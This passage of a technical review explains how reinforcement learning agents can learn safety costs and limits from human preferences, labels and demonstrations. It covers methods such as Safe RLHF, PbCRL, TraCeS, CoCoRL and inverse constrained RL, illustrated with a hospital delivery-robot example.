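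The size of a unit of cost also depends on how consistent the rater is. Each extra unit multiplies the odds that the rater calls a run worse by e, or about 2.7. If Ana calls Route 1 worse every time, the best-fitting difference in cost is infinite, so her answers show which route is worse but not by how much.

### The anchor in Safe RLHF

An absolute limit needs a run or judgement that ties the scale to a fixed point. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) found one while training chatbots. Their crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and agreed with each other more often (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave one overall judgement (62%). The helpfulness judgements trained a reward model, and the harmlessness judgements trained a cost model.

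The anchor is an additional label that marks each response as harmful or harmless. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset paper, writes it as s = +1 for harmful and s = −1 for harmless. Adding a loss of −log σ(s·C(y)) for each response y pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) then defines a response as safe if and only if its cost is at most zero. The rest of Safe RLHF is ordinary constrained training, with a Lagrange multiplier on the learned cost. It doesn't formally guarantee that the finished chatbot meets the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tries to supply such a guarantee.

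Labels like these would centre Ana's model on her limit. Her costs of 4 and 1 would become 2 and −1, and her limit of 2 would become 0. The hospital would not have to choose d_i separately, but whoever answers "is this harmful?" would also set the limit. For example, a nurse who answers on Ana's behalf would be deciding how much Ana should put up with.

### Right order, wrong average

A cost model can rank every run correctly, and correctly classify each one as over or under the limit, yet still let the agent exceed the limit on average. Suppose Ana's limit is 2, and her model predicts how far each route's cost is above or below that limit. It predicts 0.5 for Route 1, where the true value is 2, and correctly predicts −1 for Route 2. If the robot may choose at random, it can now take Route 1 two-thirds of the time, because 2/3 × 0.5 − 1/3 × 1 = 0. Ana's true expected cost is then 3, which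 is 1 over her limit.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* argues that the Bradley–Terry model tends to underestimate the average cost. One accident often leads to others, so a few runs have very high true costs, but the distribution of fitted costs is roughly symmetric. The proposed method, PbCRL, trains the cost model Ĉ on a sum of three losses.

The first is the comparison loss given above. The second uses the harmful-or-harmless labels:

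harmless run: −log σ(−Ĉ(x))

harmful run: −log σ(Ĉ(x) − δ)

With δ = 0, this is the same anchor as in Safe RLHF. A positive δ creates a "dead zone" and pushes the costs of harmful runs further above zero. If a harmful run has a cost of 0.5, the upward push is 0.38 with δ = 0 and 0.62 with δ = 1.

The third loss is −ζ · Var(Ĉ)/H, where Var(Ĉ) is the variance of the costs in a batch of runs, H measures how mixed the comparison answers are, and ζ is a small weight. It rewards the model for spreading the costs out, because the agent learns little about which actions to avoid if all runs have nearly the same cost.

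The researchers prove that the dead zone raises the learned cost of every harmful run. Their proof covers only the second loss and doesn't show that the costs rise by the right amount. The experiments suggest that the amount matters, since a δ of 1 worked best and a δ of 2 made the agent too cautious.

Training has two stages. The cost model first learns from 18,000 queries about recorded runs. The agent then starts training on the learned costs, and a further 2,000 queries about its new runs keep the model up to date. In this stage the algorithm also adjusts δ so that the share of runs the model classes as harmful matches the share with harmful labels. On a simulated navigation task called Goal, where the cost limit was 20, the true cost was 18.5 with the second stage and 22.7 without it.

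The table shows the average true costs on Goal and two harder navigation tasks. The "standard" model is Safe RLHF's cost learning adapted to these tasks, and RLSF is an earlier method that learns a yes-or-no cost for each step.

| Task | Limit | Agent given the true costs | PbCRL | Standard model | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 20.1 |
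| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 4.3 |

PbCRL earned nearly as much reward as the agent with the true costs on Goal and Button, and about a third less on Push. RLSF kept well within the limits but earned very little reward. The standard model did much better on three simulated running and walking tasks, where its costs were between 4.9 and 5.9 against a limit of 5.

On the Button task, the standard model classified 82% of runs correctly and PbCRL's model 80%, yet the agent trained on the standard model went over the limit by more than a quarter. The standard model estimated that agent's average cost at −0.5, which is within the limit. A hospital that compared cost models only by classification accuracy could therefore easily choose the worse one.

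Lowering the standard model's limit also reduced the true cost, but gave a worse trade-off between reward and safety. Lowering the limit would also be hard with real raters, because it exists only in their labels and nobody would know how far to lower it.

In these control tasks, a program that knew the true costs, rather than a person, answered all 20,000 queries without mistakes. The recorded runs came from an agent trained on the true costs, which a hospital wouldn't have. A small test on a language model used human labels from Safe RLHF's dataset. Another language model judged the results, and PbCRL's win rate for harmlessness was 82.1%, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF.

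The standard model may do poorly partly because the raters' answers are free of errors. Such answers give the order of two runs but not how far apart they are, so the model has to infer the distance from how costs add up over many steps. Human raters are less consistent, which would give the model more information about distances but less reliable information about the order. PbCRL assumes consistent answers, so its advantage could grow or shrink with real people.

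### One label for a whole run

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, do without comparisons. Each run gets one label, safe or unsafe, and the model has to work out which steps were responsible. Their simpler version learns a cost for each step and a total budget b, with

P(run is safe) = σ(b − Σ c(s_t,a_t))

Adding the same constant to the budget and the total cost changes neither this probability nor the constraint, but Low and Kumar think it makes accurate estimates harder to obtain. Agents trained with this version broke the limit of 25 on several tasks, in one case with an average cost of 284.

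Their preferred version, TraCeS, multiplies a score for each step:

P(run is safe) = p_0 × p_1 × … × p_(T−1)

If the estimated probability that the run is safe falls from 0.9 to 0.45 at some step, that step's score, p_t, is 0.5. The step's cost is −log p_t, so adding costs is equivalent to multiplying scores, and the agent must keep the expected total cost below −log 0.9, or about 0.105. If the costs are undiscounted and the model is right, this ensures that at least 90% of runs are safe. Discounting shrinks the later costs and weakens the guarantee. With labels supplied by a script, TraCeS kept the average true cost within the limit on all twelve simulated tasks. It needed between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled runs on the eight tasks in the main results.

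The cost that TraCeS learns peaks around the moment when the true running total reaches 25, where the label changes, so it does not quite measure the harm of each step. If Ana can tolerate five disturbances a night but not six, TraCeS will assign most of the cost to the sixth, even though it may have been no louder than the first. The learned cost is good enough for keeping the robot within her limit, but it would be misleading as an estimate of c_i(s,a), which the hospital might want to reuse with a different limit.

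### Harm that builds up

Ana's sixth disturbance of the night may also really be worse than her first. If so, a cost function of the current state and action can be correct only if the state includes what has already happened that night.

Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, learn this kind of harm from runs labelled with no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. In one example, a self-driving car speeds through puddles, and people might tolerate occasional splashes but not frequent ones. The side effect is mild if the car speeds through puddles for more than a quarter of its route with nobody nearby, and severe if it does so near pedestrians.

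The learned model is a memory with a handful of nodes. Each step of the run becomes a few yes-or-no facts, such as "puddle with pedestrians" and "high speed", which determine the probability of moving from each node to another. At the end of the run, the model outputs a severity. Combining the current node with the ordinary state gives a new state that contains the relevant history, so the standard methods for constrained problems work again.

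The memory needs enough nodes for the model to classify runs accurately. In the driving task, after training on 300 runs, the model classified 67% of 1,155 new runs correctly with four nodes and 89% with seven. In a task where an agent pushes a box and may dirty a rug, accuracy was 91% with 75 training runs and eight nodes.

Srivastava and colleagues then set a separate limit on how often side effects of each severity may occur, so nobody has to decide how many mild splashes equal a severe one. Before the agents learned about side effects, 95% of runs in the box task and all runs in the driving task ended with a severe one. With both limits at zero, the method eliminated side effects in 10,000 simulated runs of each task when agents were allowed to lose up to 20% on the main objective in the box task and 15% in the driving task. The box task had no solution when the allowed loss was only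 15%.

The limits are set for each level of severity, not for each pedestrian. The memory could count how often the car had splashed people, but it could not record whether it was the same person every time. The robot would need a memory of what it had done to Ana to apply her limit.

### Asking for the reason

People can also give reasons for their comparisons. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a person watches two short clips of a simulated racing car and says whether each is safe. If exactly one is safe, that clip is automatically preferred. If both are safe, the person picks the better one.

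The target probability depends on the reason for the preference. It is 1 when safety decides the comparison and 0.75 when something else does, such as speed. Since σ(1.1) is about 0.75, training moves the difference between the clips towards about 1.1 for an ordinary preference, and towards the largest value the model can produce for a safety preference. The reason therefore provides some of the information about distance that a comparison alone lacks.

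Collecting the labels added little time, raising the average per query from 7.4 to 7.9 seconds. After 500 queries, the car drove onto the grass significantly less, though it also covered less of the track. A second person labelled the same clips. Excluding skipped queries, the two labellers disagreed on 2% of queries with an unsafe clip and 23% of the rest.

The method produces a single reward model, with no separate cost or limit. Two unsafe clips get a target of 0.5, and so do two equally good safe clips, so the target discards yes-or-no answers that could have anchored a cost model. Combining everything into one reward also brings back trade-offs between harms. In a version with potholes and other cars, slightly reducing the weight on car crashes led to more crashes, which also pushed the car into more potholes.

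### When raters want different things

Safe RLHF's raters answered a separate question about harm. Often the only data are overall preferences from many people with different aims. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that each person's reward is the sum of two parts:

r(s,a,z) = r_user(s,a,z) + r_share(s,a)

Here z stands for whatever makes the raters differ, which the algorithm doesn't observe. The shared part of their reward is −K for any unsafe action and zero otherwise. If K is larger than any difference that personal aims could make over a run, every rater prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model fitted to unlimited data will also score every safe run above every unsafe one.

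The model also learns the personal aims of whoever gives the most answers. Lin and Brown show that when one type of rater supplies more than a certain share of the data, the model's ranking becomes identical to that type's. With ten possible runs, their formula puts that share between 50% and 90%, depending on where the raters disagree. In their test, one type supplied ten times as much data as the others, and the model gave too much reward to what that type wanted, although it still ranked safe runs above unsafe ones.

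The proposed remedy is for the agent to learn a set of skills from the different raters' preferences and combine them to do a new task, instead of adding up rewards. The skills are all safe if the assumption holds. In the experiments, this lowered safety costs considerably without an explicit cost function.

The assumption suits collisions better than noise. Everyone wants the robot to avoid hitting people, but a loud delivery at 2:00 harms Ana, who loses sleep, and helps Ben, who is on shift and waiting for the medicine. In Lin and Brown's terms, Ana's lost sleep belongs to the personal part, which their method sets aside as irrelevant to the new task.

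### One model per person, or one for everyone

The designer can keep Ana's lost sleep in the calculation by fitting a separate cost model to each person's answers, or by fitting a shared model, c(s,a,z_i), whose inputs are the state, the action and facts about person i. For a patient, z_i might include age, hearing and whether they sleep lightly. The designer chooses and records z_i, unlike Lin and Brown's z, which is hidden.

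The choice depends mostly on how many answers each person can give. As a rough guide, suppose the error from having too little data is √(m/N), where m is the number of quantities the model has to learn and N is the number of comparisons it learns from. For example, 100 patients might make 50 comparisons each.

| | Quantities to learn | Comparisons available | Error from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|
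| Separate model for each patient | 20 | 50 | 0.63 |
| Same model for all patients | 20 | 5,000 | 0.06 |
| Shared model with personal features | 40 | 5,000 | 0.09 |

The shared models also have an error that more data won't remove. The model in the second row leaves out everything that distinguishes Ana from the average patient, and the one in the third row leaves out whatever isn't in z_i. If Ana's true costs are 0.3 away from the average, the model for all patients is still likely to be closer to them than her own model, but if they are 2 away, her own model is clearly better.

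Ana would have to make 5,000 comparisons herself to get a separate model's error down to 0.06. Kazantzidis and colleagues' comparisons took about seven seconds each. At that rate, 5,000 comparisons would take her nearly ten hours, while her 50 take about six minutes. Chloe, who is only visiting, will probably make none, so only a shared model can estimate a cost for her.

The designer can combine the two approaches by starting from the shared model and adding a personal correction for Ana, which stays small until she has given enough answers to justify a larger one. Sharing the cost function and learning only each person's limit, which is a single number, would require even fewer answers. Lin and Brown consider a similar arrangement in an appendix to their paper, with a shared cost and a separate tolerance for each user.

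The missing constant also differs between people, so learning it requires a few yes-or-no answers from each person. A shared model fitted to everyone's comparisons can show that Route 1 is 3 units worse than Route 2 for light sleepers. But pooling the yes-or-no answers as well will put the zero point near the average patient's limit, which could be too high for Ana and needlessly strict for another patient.

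### A floor for a protected group

Learning one model per group is a middle option between one per person and one for everyone. Latham and Moharrami's method learns two reward models from comparisons, one for a target population and one, r_2, for a protected group. It then maximises the target population's expected reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, while keeping the protected group's expected reward above a floor, J_min. Reversing the signs turns this floor into a harm limit, with cost −r_2 and limit −J_min.

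The main result bounds how far the group can fall below its floor. With a chosen level of confidence, the shortfall is at most ε, the largest error in the group's estimated reward, plus a term that shrinks as the optimisation runs longer. The bound on ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about four times as many.

A more cautious version raises the floor by ε before it looks for a policy. If it finds one, the group's true expected reward meets the original floor, with the same confidence. If it can't show that any policy meets the higher floor, it stops and reports this. In the hospital, if the estimated cost to patients could be wrong by 0.5 and their limit is 2, the robot would have to keep the estimate at or below 1.5. This margin leaves the target population worse off, but better data makes the margin smaller.

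These guarantees depend on fairly strong assumptions. Both rewards must be weighted sums of known features, and the set of prompts must be known and finite. The method covers single decisions, such as choosing a route, but not a sequence of steps. The floor needs a fixed reference point, which comparisons can't supply, and the floor protects the group only on average.

Latham and Moharrami extend the method to several groups, each with its own floor, provided that some policy exceeds every floor by a margin. A group could in principle consist of one person. Adding groups barely loosens the confidence bounds, but each group has to supply its own comparisons, so one-person groups would again require the ten hours of questions.

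Latham and Moharrami's experiment used about 74,000 pairs of chatbot responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. It included no actual protected group, so they used the safety labels for the target population and the helpfulness labels for the group. They set the floor on helpfulness at 70% of the way from the reference policy's score to the highest available, according to the learned model. The reference policy fell short of this floor by 0.24, and the trained policy by 0.0006. They note that these scores are learned and don't measure anyone's true welfare.

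### What anyone has tried with real people

None of these experiments gave a real person their own cost function and limit. Real people supplied labels in two settings. Crowdworkers judged chatbot responses for Safe RLHF, and PbCRL's language test reused that data. The result was a single cost with a single limit. Two people judged clips of a racing car for Kazantzidis and colleagues, and the result was a reward with no limit. The raters in both settings were not judging what the agent had done to them.

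*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses separate yes-or-no answers for each constraint, so in principle Ana could answer for her limit and Ben for his. But when high accuracy is required, the number of human answers needed for the paper's guarantee grows roughly as 1/ε^8, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 256 times as many. That is an upper bound, and practical methods may need far fewer. PbCRL learned one limit from 20,000 answers, but a program gave them, not people.

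## Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

The hospital may already have recordings of its porters at work, which it can use as evidence without asking anyone questions. Suppose a porter would earn a reward of 10 for taking the direct path past Ana's bed and 9 for a detour, and he takes the detour every time. If these rewards cover everything he cares about, he gives up 1 on each trip for no visible reason. The most likely explanation is that something on the direct path is off limits. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) turns this reasoning into an algorithm.

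Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour, so ICRL methods usually take the reward as given and look only for the constraint. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes there is no hidden constraint and looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour optimal.

### Plan, compare, forbid

On the small ward below, a porter pushes a trolley from Start to Goal, moving one square at a time up, down, left or right. He receives a reward of −1 for each move.

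| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Start | A | Goal |
| Row 2 | B | C | D |
| Row 3 | E | F | G |
| Row 4 | H | I | J |

The quickest route, through A, takes two moves. The porter goes Start–B–E–F–G–D–Goal, which takes six. The algorithm has the map, the reward and a recording of his route, and works in rounds:

1. With no constraints, the agent plans the two-move route through A. The porter never enters A, so the algorithm forbids it.
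2. The agent plans again and finds a four-move route through B, C and D. The porter uses B and D but never C, so the algorithm forbids C.
3. The agent's best route is now the same as the porter's, so the algorithm stops.

The porter never entered H, I or J either. The algorithm leaves them open because a route through row 4 takes eight moves, so it is never the agent's best plan.

### The most likely constraint

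Real porters don't take the best available route every time. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assume that a demonstrator usually takes high-reward paths but sometimes settles for less. If C is the set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of a path ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ | C) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z(C) if C allows ξ, and 0 otherwise

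Z(C) is the sum of e^(βR) over every path that C allows, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β says how closely the demonstrator sticks to the best paths. For N independent demonstrations, the probability of the whole set D is

P(D | C) = (1 / Z(C)^N) · Π e^(βR(ξ))

as long as C allows all of them. The product depends only on the rewards of the demonstrated paths, so C can't change it. The only way to make the demonstrations more probable is to shrink Z(C) by forbidding paths that nobody took even though their rewards made them likely.

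In the ward example, suppose the porter considers only the four routes that cross in a single row, and that β = 1.

| Forbidden squares | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 (the porter's) | Row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| A | – | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| A, C | – | – | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| A, C, I | – | – | 100% | – |

Forbidding A and C makes the porter's route more than fifty times as probable. Forbidding I as well raises the route's probability from 88% to 100%, although he had little reason to go that way anyway. Without some check, the most likely constraint is always the one that forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do.

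As a check, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time, choosing the one that rules out the most remaining probability, and stop when the next one barely improves the fit. They measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted paths match the recorded ones exactly. On the ward, forbidding A and then C lowers the divergence by about 2.0 each time, and forbidding I lowers it by 0.13. With the threshold of 0.1 used in their main examples, the algorithm would wrongly forbid I. If the porter were twice as sensitive to extra moves (β = 2), forbidding I would lower the divergence by only 0.02, and the algorithm would stop at A and C.

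Adding constraints one at a time can miss the best combination, but after i rounds the chosen constraints still rule out at least a fraction 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best i constraints would rule out. This fraction is 75% for two constraints and never falls below about 63%.

In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, all the constraints the algorithm found were real, but it missed some, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm could reproduce the recorded behaviour closely even though many of the constraints it inferred were false.

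Scobee and Sastry also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned a reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty, then divided the floor into one-foot squares and looked for constraints. The algorithm correctly identified the obstacle as a constraint, but also identified three empty squares as constraints.

This method can find a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If one porter in a hundred cuts through A, the algorithm can't forbid A, because that would make his recorded trip impossible.

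### A classifier for larger problems

A list of squares is no use when the state is a camera image or the angles of a robot's joints. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list with a neural network, ζ(s,a), that estimates the probability that action a is allowed in state s. The probability that a whole run τ is allowed, ζ(τ), is the product of these over its steps. Each training update moves the network's parameters in the direction

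(average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the agent's runs)

where ∇ log ζ is the change to the parameters that raises log ζ fastest. The update therefore raises ζ for what the demonstrator did and lowers it for what the agent does. Where they behave alike, the two terms cancel. The agent then retrains under the new classifier, and the rounds continue as on the ward. An extra term penalises the network for every run to which it gives a probability below 1, which discourages it from forbidding more than it needs to.

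There are two ways to turn ζ into a cost. Anwar and colleagues use 1 − ζ, with a limit just above zero. Liu and colleagues describe using −log ζ, which turns the product of ζ over a run into a sum of costs, as in TraCeS.

| Probability that the action is allowed | Cost as 1 − ζ | Cost as −log ζ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.6 |

Neither version measures how bad the action is. A cost of 4.6 means the network is 99% sure the action is forbidden, and it would be the same whether the action would wake Ana or break her arm. If the hospital set a limit of 2 on these costs, that limit wouldn't correspond to any particular level of harm to Ana. Only a limit close to zero has a clear meaning.

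Anwar and colleagues tested the method on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 113 numbers. The robot earned reward for distance from its starting point and could move backwards more easily than forwards, but a hidden rule forbade it from going back past a certain line. The trained agent matched the expert's reward and followed the rule. They then applied the learned constraint to a different robot with a different reward, and to an Ant with two legs disabled. Both also reached the expert's level.

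Two simpler methods failed this second test. Their agents never broke the rule, but they earned less reward than an agent that had no information about it, which suggests that the learned constraints forbade far too much. One of these methods had matched the full method on the original task, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence that the learned constraint is correct.

### Why several constraints fit

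The porter's route on the ward is consistent with a constraint that forbids only A and C, one that also forbids I, or one that forbids all five squares he never entered. If A, C and H had wet floors, the route would also be consistent with a rule against wet floors. Each of these constraints makes his route the best available, so the hospital cannot identify the constraint from his trips between Start and Goal, no matter how many it records.

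Preferring the fewest constraints selects A and C. The porter's behaviour also supports this choice, because he made four extra moves to avoid those two squares, while staying out of row 4 required no extra moves. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish constraints that explain a sacrifice from constraints that make little difference to behaviour.

But a constraint that makes no difference on these trips may matter on others. Suppose visitors sit at I, and Chloe is there today. Nobody going from Start to Goal has any reason to pass her, so the recordings contain no sign that I is off limits. A robot that later has to go from H to J would go straight through I.

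### Treating everything undemonstrated as unsafe

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by making the opposite assumption. Its method, CoCoRL, treats only the demonstrators' policies and mixtures of them as safe. Mixtures are safe because the limits apply to expected totals. If one porter's policy has an expected cost to Ana of 1 and another's has an expected cost of 2, choosing between them at random gives an expected cost between 1 and 2, which is within a limit of 2.

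CoCoRL describes each demonstrated policy by its expected totals for a set of features, such as minutes spent beside Ana's bed. The true costs must be weighted sums of these features, but the weights, the cost limits and the demonstrators' rewards can all be unknown. The safe set consists of every policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. The demonstrators don't have to be efficient as long as they are safe.

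A drawback of CoCoRL is that it makes the agent very cautious. Suppose one porter averages 1 minute beside Ana's bed and 3 interruptions of Ben's work, and another averages 3 minutes and 1 interruption. CoCoRL allows a policy that averages 2 minutes and 2 interruptions. It doesn't allow one that averages 1 of each, which looks better for both people, because nothing in the data shows that minutes and interruptions are bad. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, because for any policy outside the set, there are possible constraints that would make it unsafe and all the demonstrators' policies optimal.

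CoCoRL was consistently safe in tests on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and 10 squares that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. Its reward approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew. These results are averages over 100 random seeds. In a driving simulation, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns at a junction and then drove straight across without breaking the limits, though it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. When the safe set was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car defaulted to standing still before the junction.

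### Using several tasks

More trips between Start and Goal would give the hospital no new information about row 4, but a different errand could. Suppose the porter also carries linen from H to J and goes straight through I. This trip rules out every constraint that forbids I. If he had gone around through E, F and G, taking four moves rather than two, the algorithm would have had evidence for forbidding I.

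*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm based on this idea. It assumes that the tasks have different, known rewards but share one constraint. In each round, the algorithm trains an agent for every task under the current constraint, then picks the constraint that best separates the agents' behaviour from the experts' across all tasks. Because the constraint is shared, an expert passing through a place on one task counts against forbidding that place on any task.

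The main test used a maze that a simulated ant robot had to cross in ten tasks with different starts and goals. The robot could walk through the walls, at a cost of 1 per step. The experts avoided the walls, and the algorithm had to work out where they were. With data from one task, it learned walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate maps and then averaging them, or taking the highest value in each square, also failed. Training one constraint on all ten tasks recovered roughly the right maze.

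Ten tasks were enough there, but guaranteeing that the agent finds the exact constraint requires many more. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each policy must be optimal and use up its limit, and none may be a mixture of the others. The ward has 12 squares and four moves, so it would need 48 policies. Kim and colleagues consider this requirement too strong and prove a weaker guarantee. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, an agent that learns from enough recorded tasks will be nearly as safe as the experts on average. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but halving the permitted error requires four times as many tasks.

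Kim and colleagues argue that CoCoRL may do very badly on a new task because it confines the agent to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour. For example, it would miss the policy with 1 minute and 1 interruption. Their own method avoids this problem by also assuming that the designer knows each task's reward and that the true constraint is among the candidates. A hospital that can't be sure of either would be safer with CoCoRL, provided it can tolerate a robot that often stands still.

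### Would a penalty do as well?

In the opening example, the direct path has a reward of 10 and the detour 9. A designer could explain the porter's choice of the detour without a constraint, by assuming a penalty of 1.5 on the direct path. That path would then be worth 8.5 to him, less than the detour's 9. Now suppose the detour gets longer and its reward falls to 8.

| | Direct path | Detour | Agent's choice |
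|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with penalty | 8.5 | 9 | Detour |
| Training, with constraint | Forbidden | 9 | Detour |
| Longer detour, with penalty | 8.5 | 8 | Direct path |
| Longer detour, with constraint | Forbidden | 8 | Detour |

The two agents behave identically in training but differently as soon as the reward changes. Liu and colleagues give a general version of this example to show that constraints and penalties carry over differently to new situations.

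The example doesn't show that the constrained agent is right about the porter. His choice of 9 over 10 shows only that avoiding the direct path is worth more than 1 to him. Perhaps he would go past Ana's bed to save 2. The hospital could find out from recordings of days when the detour was longer. If he took the direct path on those days, he was trading harm off against reward, and a penalty describes him better. But a harm limit is supposed to hold however much reward is on offer, so the hospital needs the constraint even if the porter was making that trade-off.

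When the limit allows some harm, the right penalty can also depend on the rewards. With rewards of 10 for Route 1 and 8 for Route 2, taking Route 1 one time in three is optimal for the hospital robot under a penalty only if Route 1's penalty is 2 higher than Route 2's, which makes the routes equally good. If the reward for Route 1 rises to 11, Ana's limit still allows that route one time in three, but the penalties now have to differ by 3, so no single penalty fits both cases. Lindner and colleagues prove that this can happen even when all the rewards are known. Kim and colleagues reply that the problem doesn't affect their algorithm, which learns one cost function but scales it separately for each task.

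Lindner and colleagues' driving experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. Agents with learned penalties mostly avoided crashes, which would have lowered their reward anyway, but they ignored speed limits and didn't keep their distance from other cars. They broke the limits substantially more often when the researchers combined the penalty with a new reward, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

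### The case for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that much of ICRL's complexity is unnecessary. In Kim and colleagues' formulation, finding the agent's policy, the multiplier λ and the cost function c are three nested problems. λ and c appear only as the product λc. If the cost function can take any non-negative value, a multiplier of 3 with a cost of 0.5 is the same as a cost of 1.5 with no multiplier. The algorithm can therefore drop λ and learn c directly by training the agent on r − c, which is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

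Hugessen and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same optimal value whenever scaling a permitted cost function up or down gives another permitted one. A classifier with outputs between 0 and 1 doesn't meet this condition, so they remove the upper bound on the network's costs and add a term that keeps those costs near zero on the expert's behavior. They report that this simpler method matches or outperforms earlier ICRL methods on a set of simulated control tasks and is easier to tune.

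This argument is convincing for training with a fixed reward, but it doesn't resolve the comparison of 8.5 with 8, because that problem comes from carrying the size of a penalty over to a new reward. The hospital could get the benefits of both methods by learning c with the simpler one and then using it as a cost with a limit of zero, instead of subtracting it from the reward. In the example, the learned cost is 1.5 on the direct path and 0 on the detour, so a limit of zero rules out the direct path however high its reward. Only whether the cost is above zero matters here, so an arbitrary scale does no harm. A real network's costs will never be exactly zero, so the limit would have to be slightly higher, and how much higher is a matter of judgement.

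### Learning without unsafe trials

In the first two rounds on the ward, the agent planned to go through A and C, the squares it later learned to avoid. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real ward the agent would roll past Ana's bed at least twice before learning that it shouldn't. An earlier method, ICSDICE, uses only existing recordings, but some of them have to come from policies that may have broken the constraint.

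Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, published in October, use safe demonstrations alone. Their method starts from a standard test for the best solution to a constrained problem, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Suppose a porter passes Ana's bed at a distance of x metres and his reward is 10 − x, because a wider berth means a longer walk. He passes at 2 metres. Moving closer would gain him 1 per metre, and he doesn't do it, so a constraint must be pushing back at the same rate:

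gain in reward per metre closer = λ × increase in c per metre closer

With the constraint c(x) = 2 − x ≤ 0, both sides equal 1 when λ = 1. If he had no reason to move in either direction, λ would be zero and we could infer nothing about a constraint from his position. One recorded trip can therefore show where the boundary is and which side is off limits.

The method then learns from the demonstrations how the trolley moves and uses this model to generate paths that would have earned more reward, such as one at 1.5 metres. Nobody has to drive the trolley along these paths. Because the porter didn't take them, the algorithm treats them as evidence of what is forbidden. The model is reliable only near the recorded trips, so the generated paths stay close to them. Zhang and colleagues report that, on simulated robots, the method produced safer behaviour from less data than existing offline methods.

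Inferred constraints have also recently been used to build safety filters, which leave a robot's normal controller alone until the robot is about to do something unsafe, then make the smallest correction that prevents it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes such filters for four simulated systems, including a quadrotor. They performed about as well as filters trained with the true safety labels.

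Yang and Sibai rely on an earlier proof that, given enough variety in the demonstrations, an ideal version of this inference finds every state from which failure is unavoidable, along with the failures themselves. For a trolley, that includes rolling fast towards Ana's bed from two metres away, when it is already too late to brake. A filter needs exactly this set, but the set would be misleading as a cost function for Ana, because nothing has happened to her yet when the trolley is two metres away, and a robot with better brakes could safely come closer. If a hospital reused a heavy trolley's constraint on a light one, the constraint would still reflect the heavy trolley's stopping distance as well as Ana's interests.

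### What the demonstrations have to be like

Most of these methods still need the right reward. Suppose the porter collects linen at F on his way to Goal, and this is worth 5 to him. His six-move route then earns 5 − 6 = −1, which beats −2 for the route through A. He would take the longer route even without a constraint, but an algorithm that counted only his moves would forbid A and C. Zhang and colleagues' main method takes the reward as given, and they consider unknown rewards only in an appendix. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) allows demonstrators to have different objectives. CoCoRL doesn't use the reward, so errors in the reward can't affect it, but it would still keep the robot out of A and C because nobody went there.

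The demonstrators must also be competent, though how competent depends on the method. Zhang and colleagues' method requires paths that no small change would improve. If the porter keeps 3 metres from the bed out of politeness when 2 would do, the learned boundary will be at 3 metres. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to their experts' actions, their algorithm no longer recovered the true constraint exactly, but the agent it produced was as safe as the noisy experts and earned more reward.

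However, being as safe as the experts is not enough if the experts themselves cause harm. If the porter rolls past Ana's bed at 2:00 every night because he doesn't know that it wakes her, every method here will learn that this is allowed, and CoCoRL will include it in its safe set.

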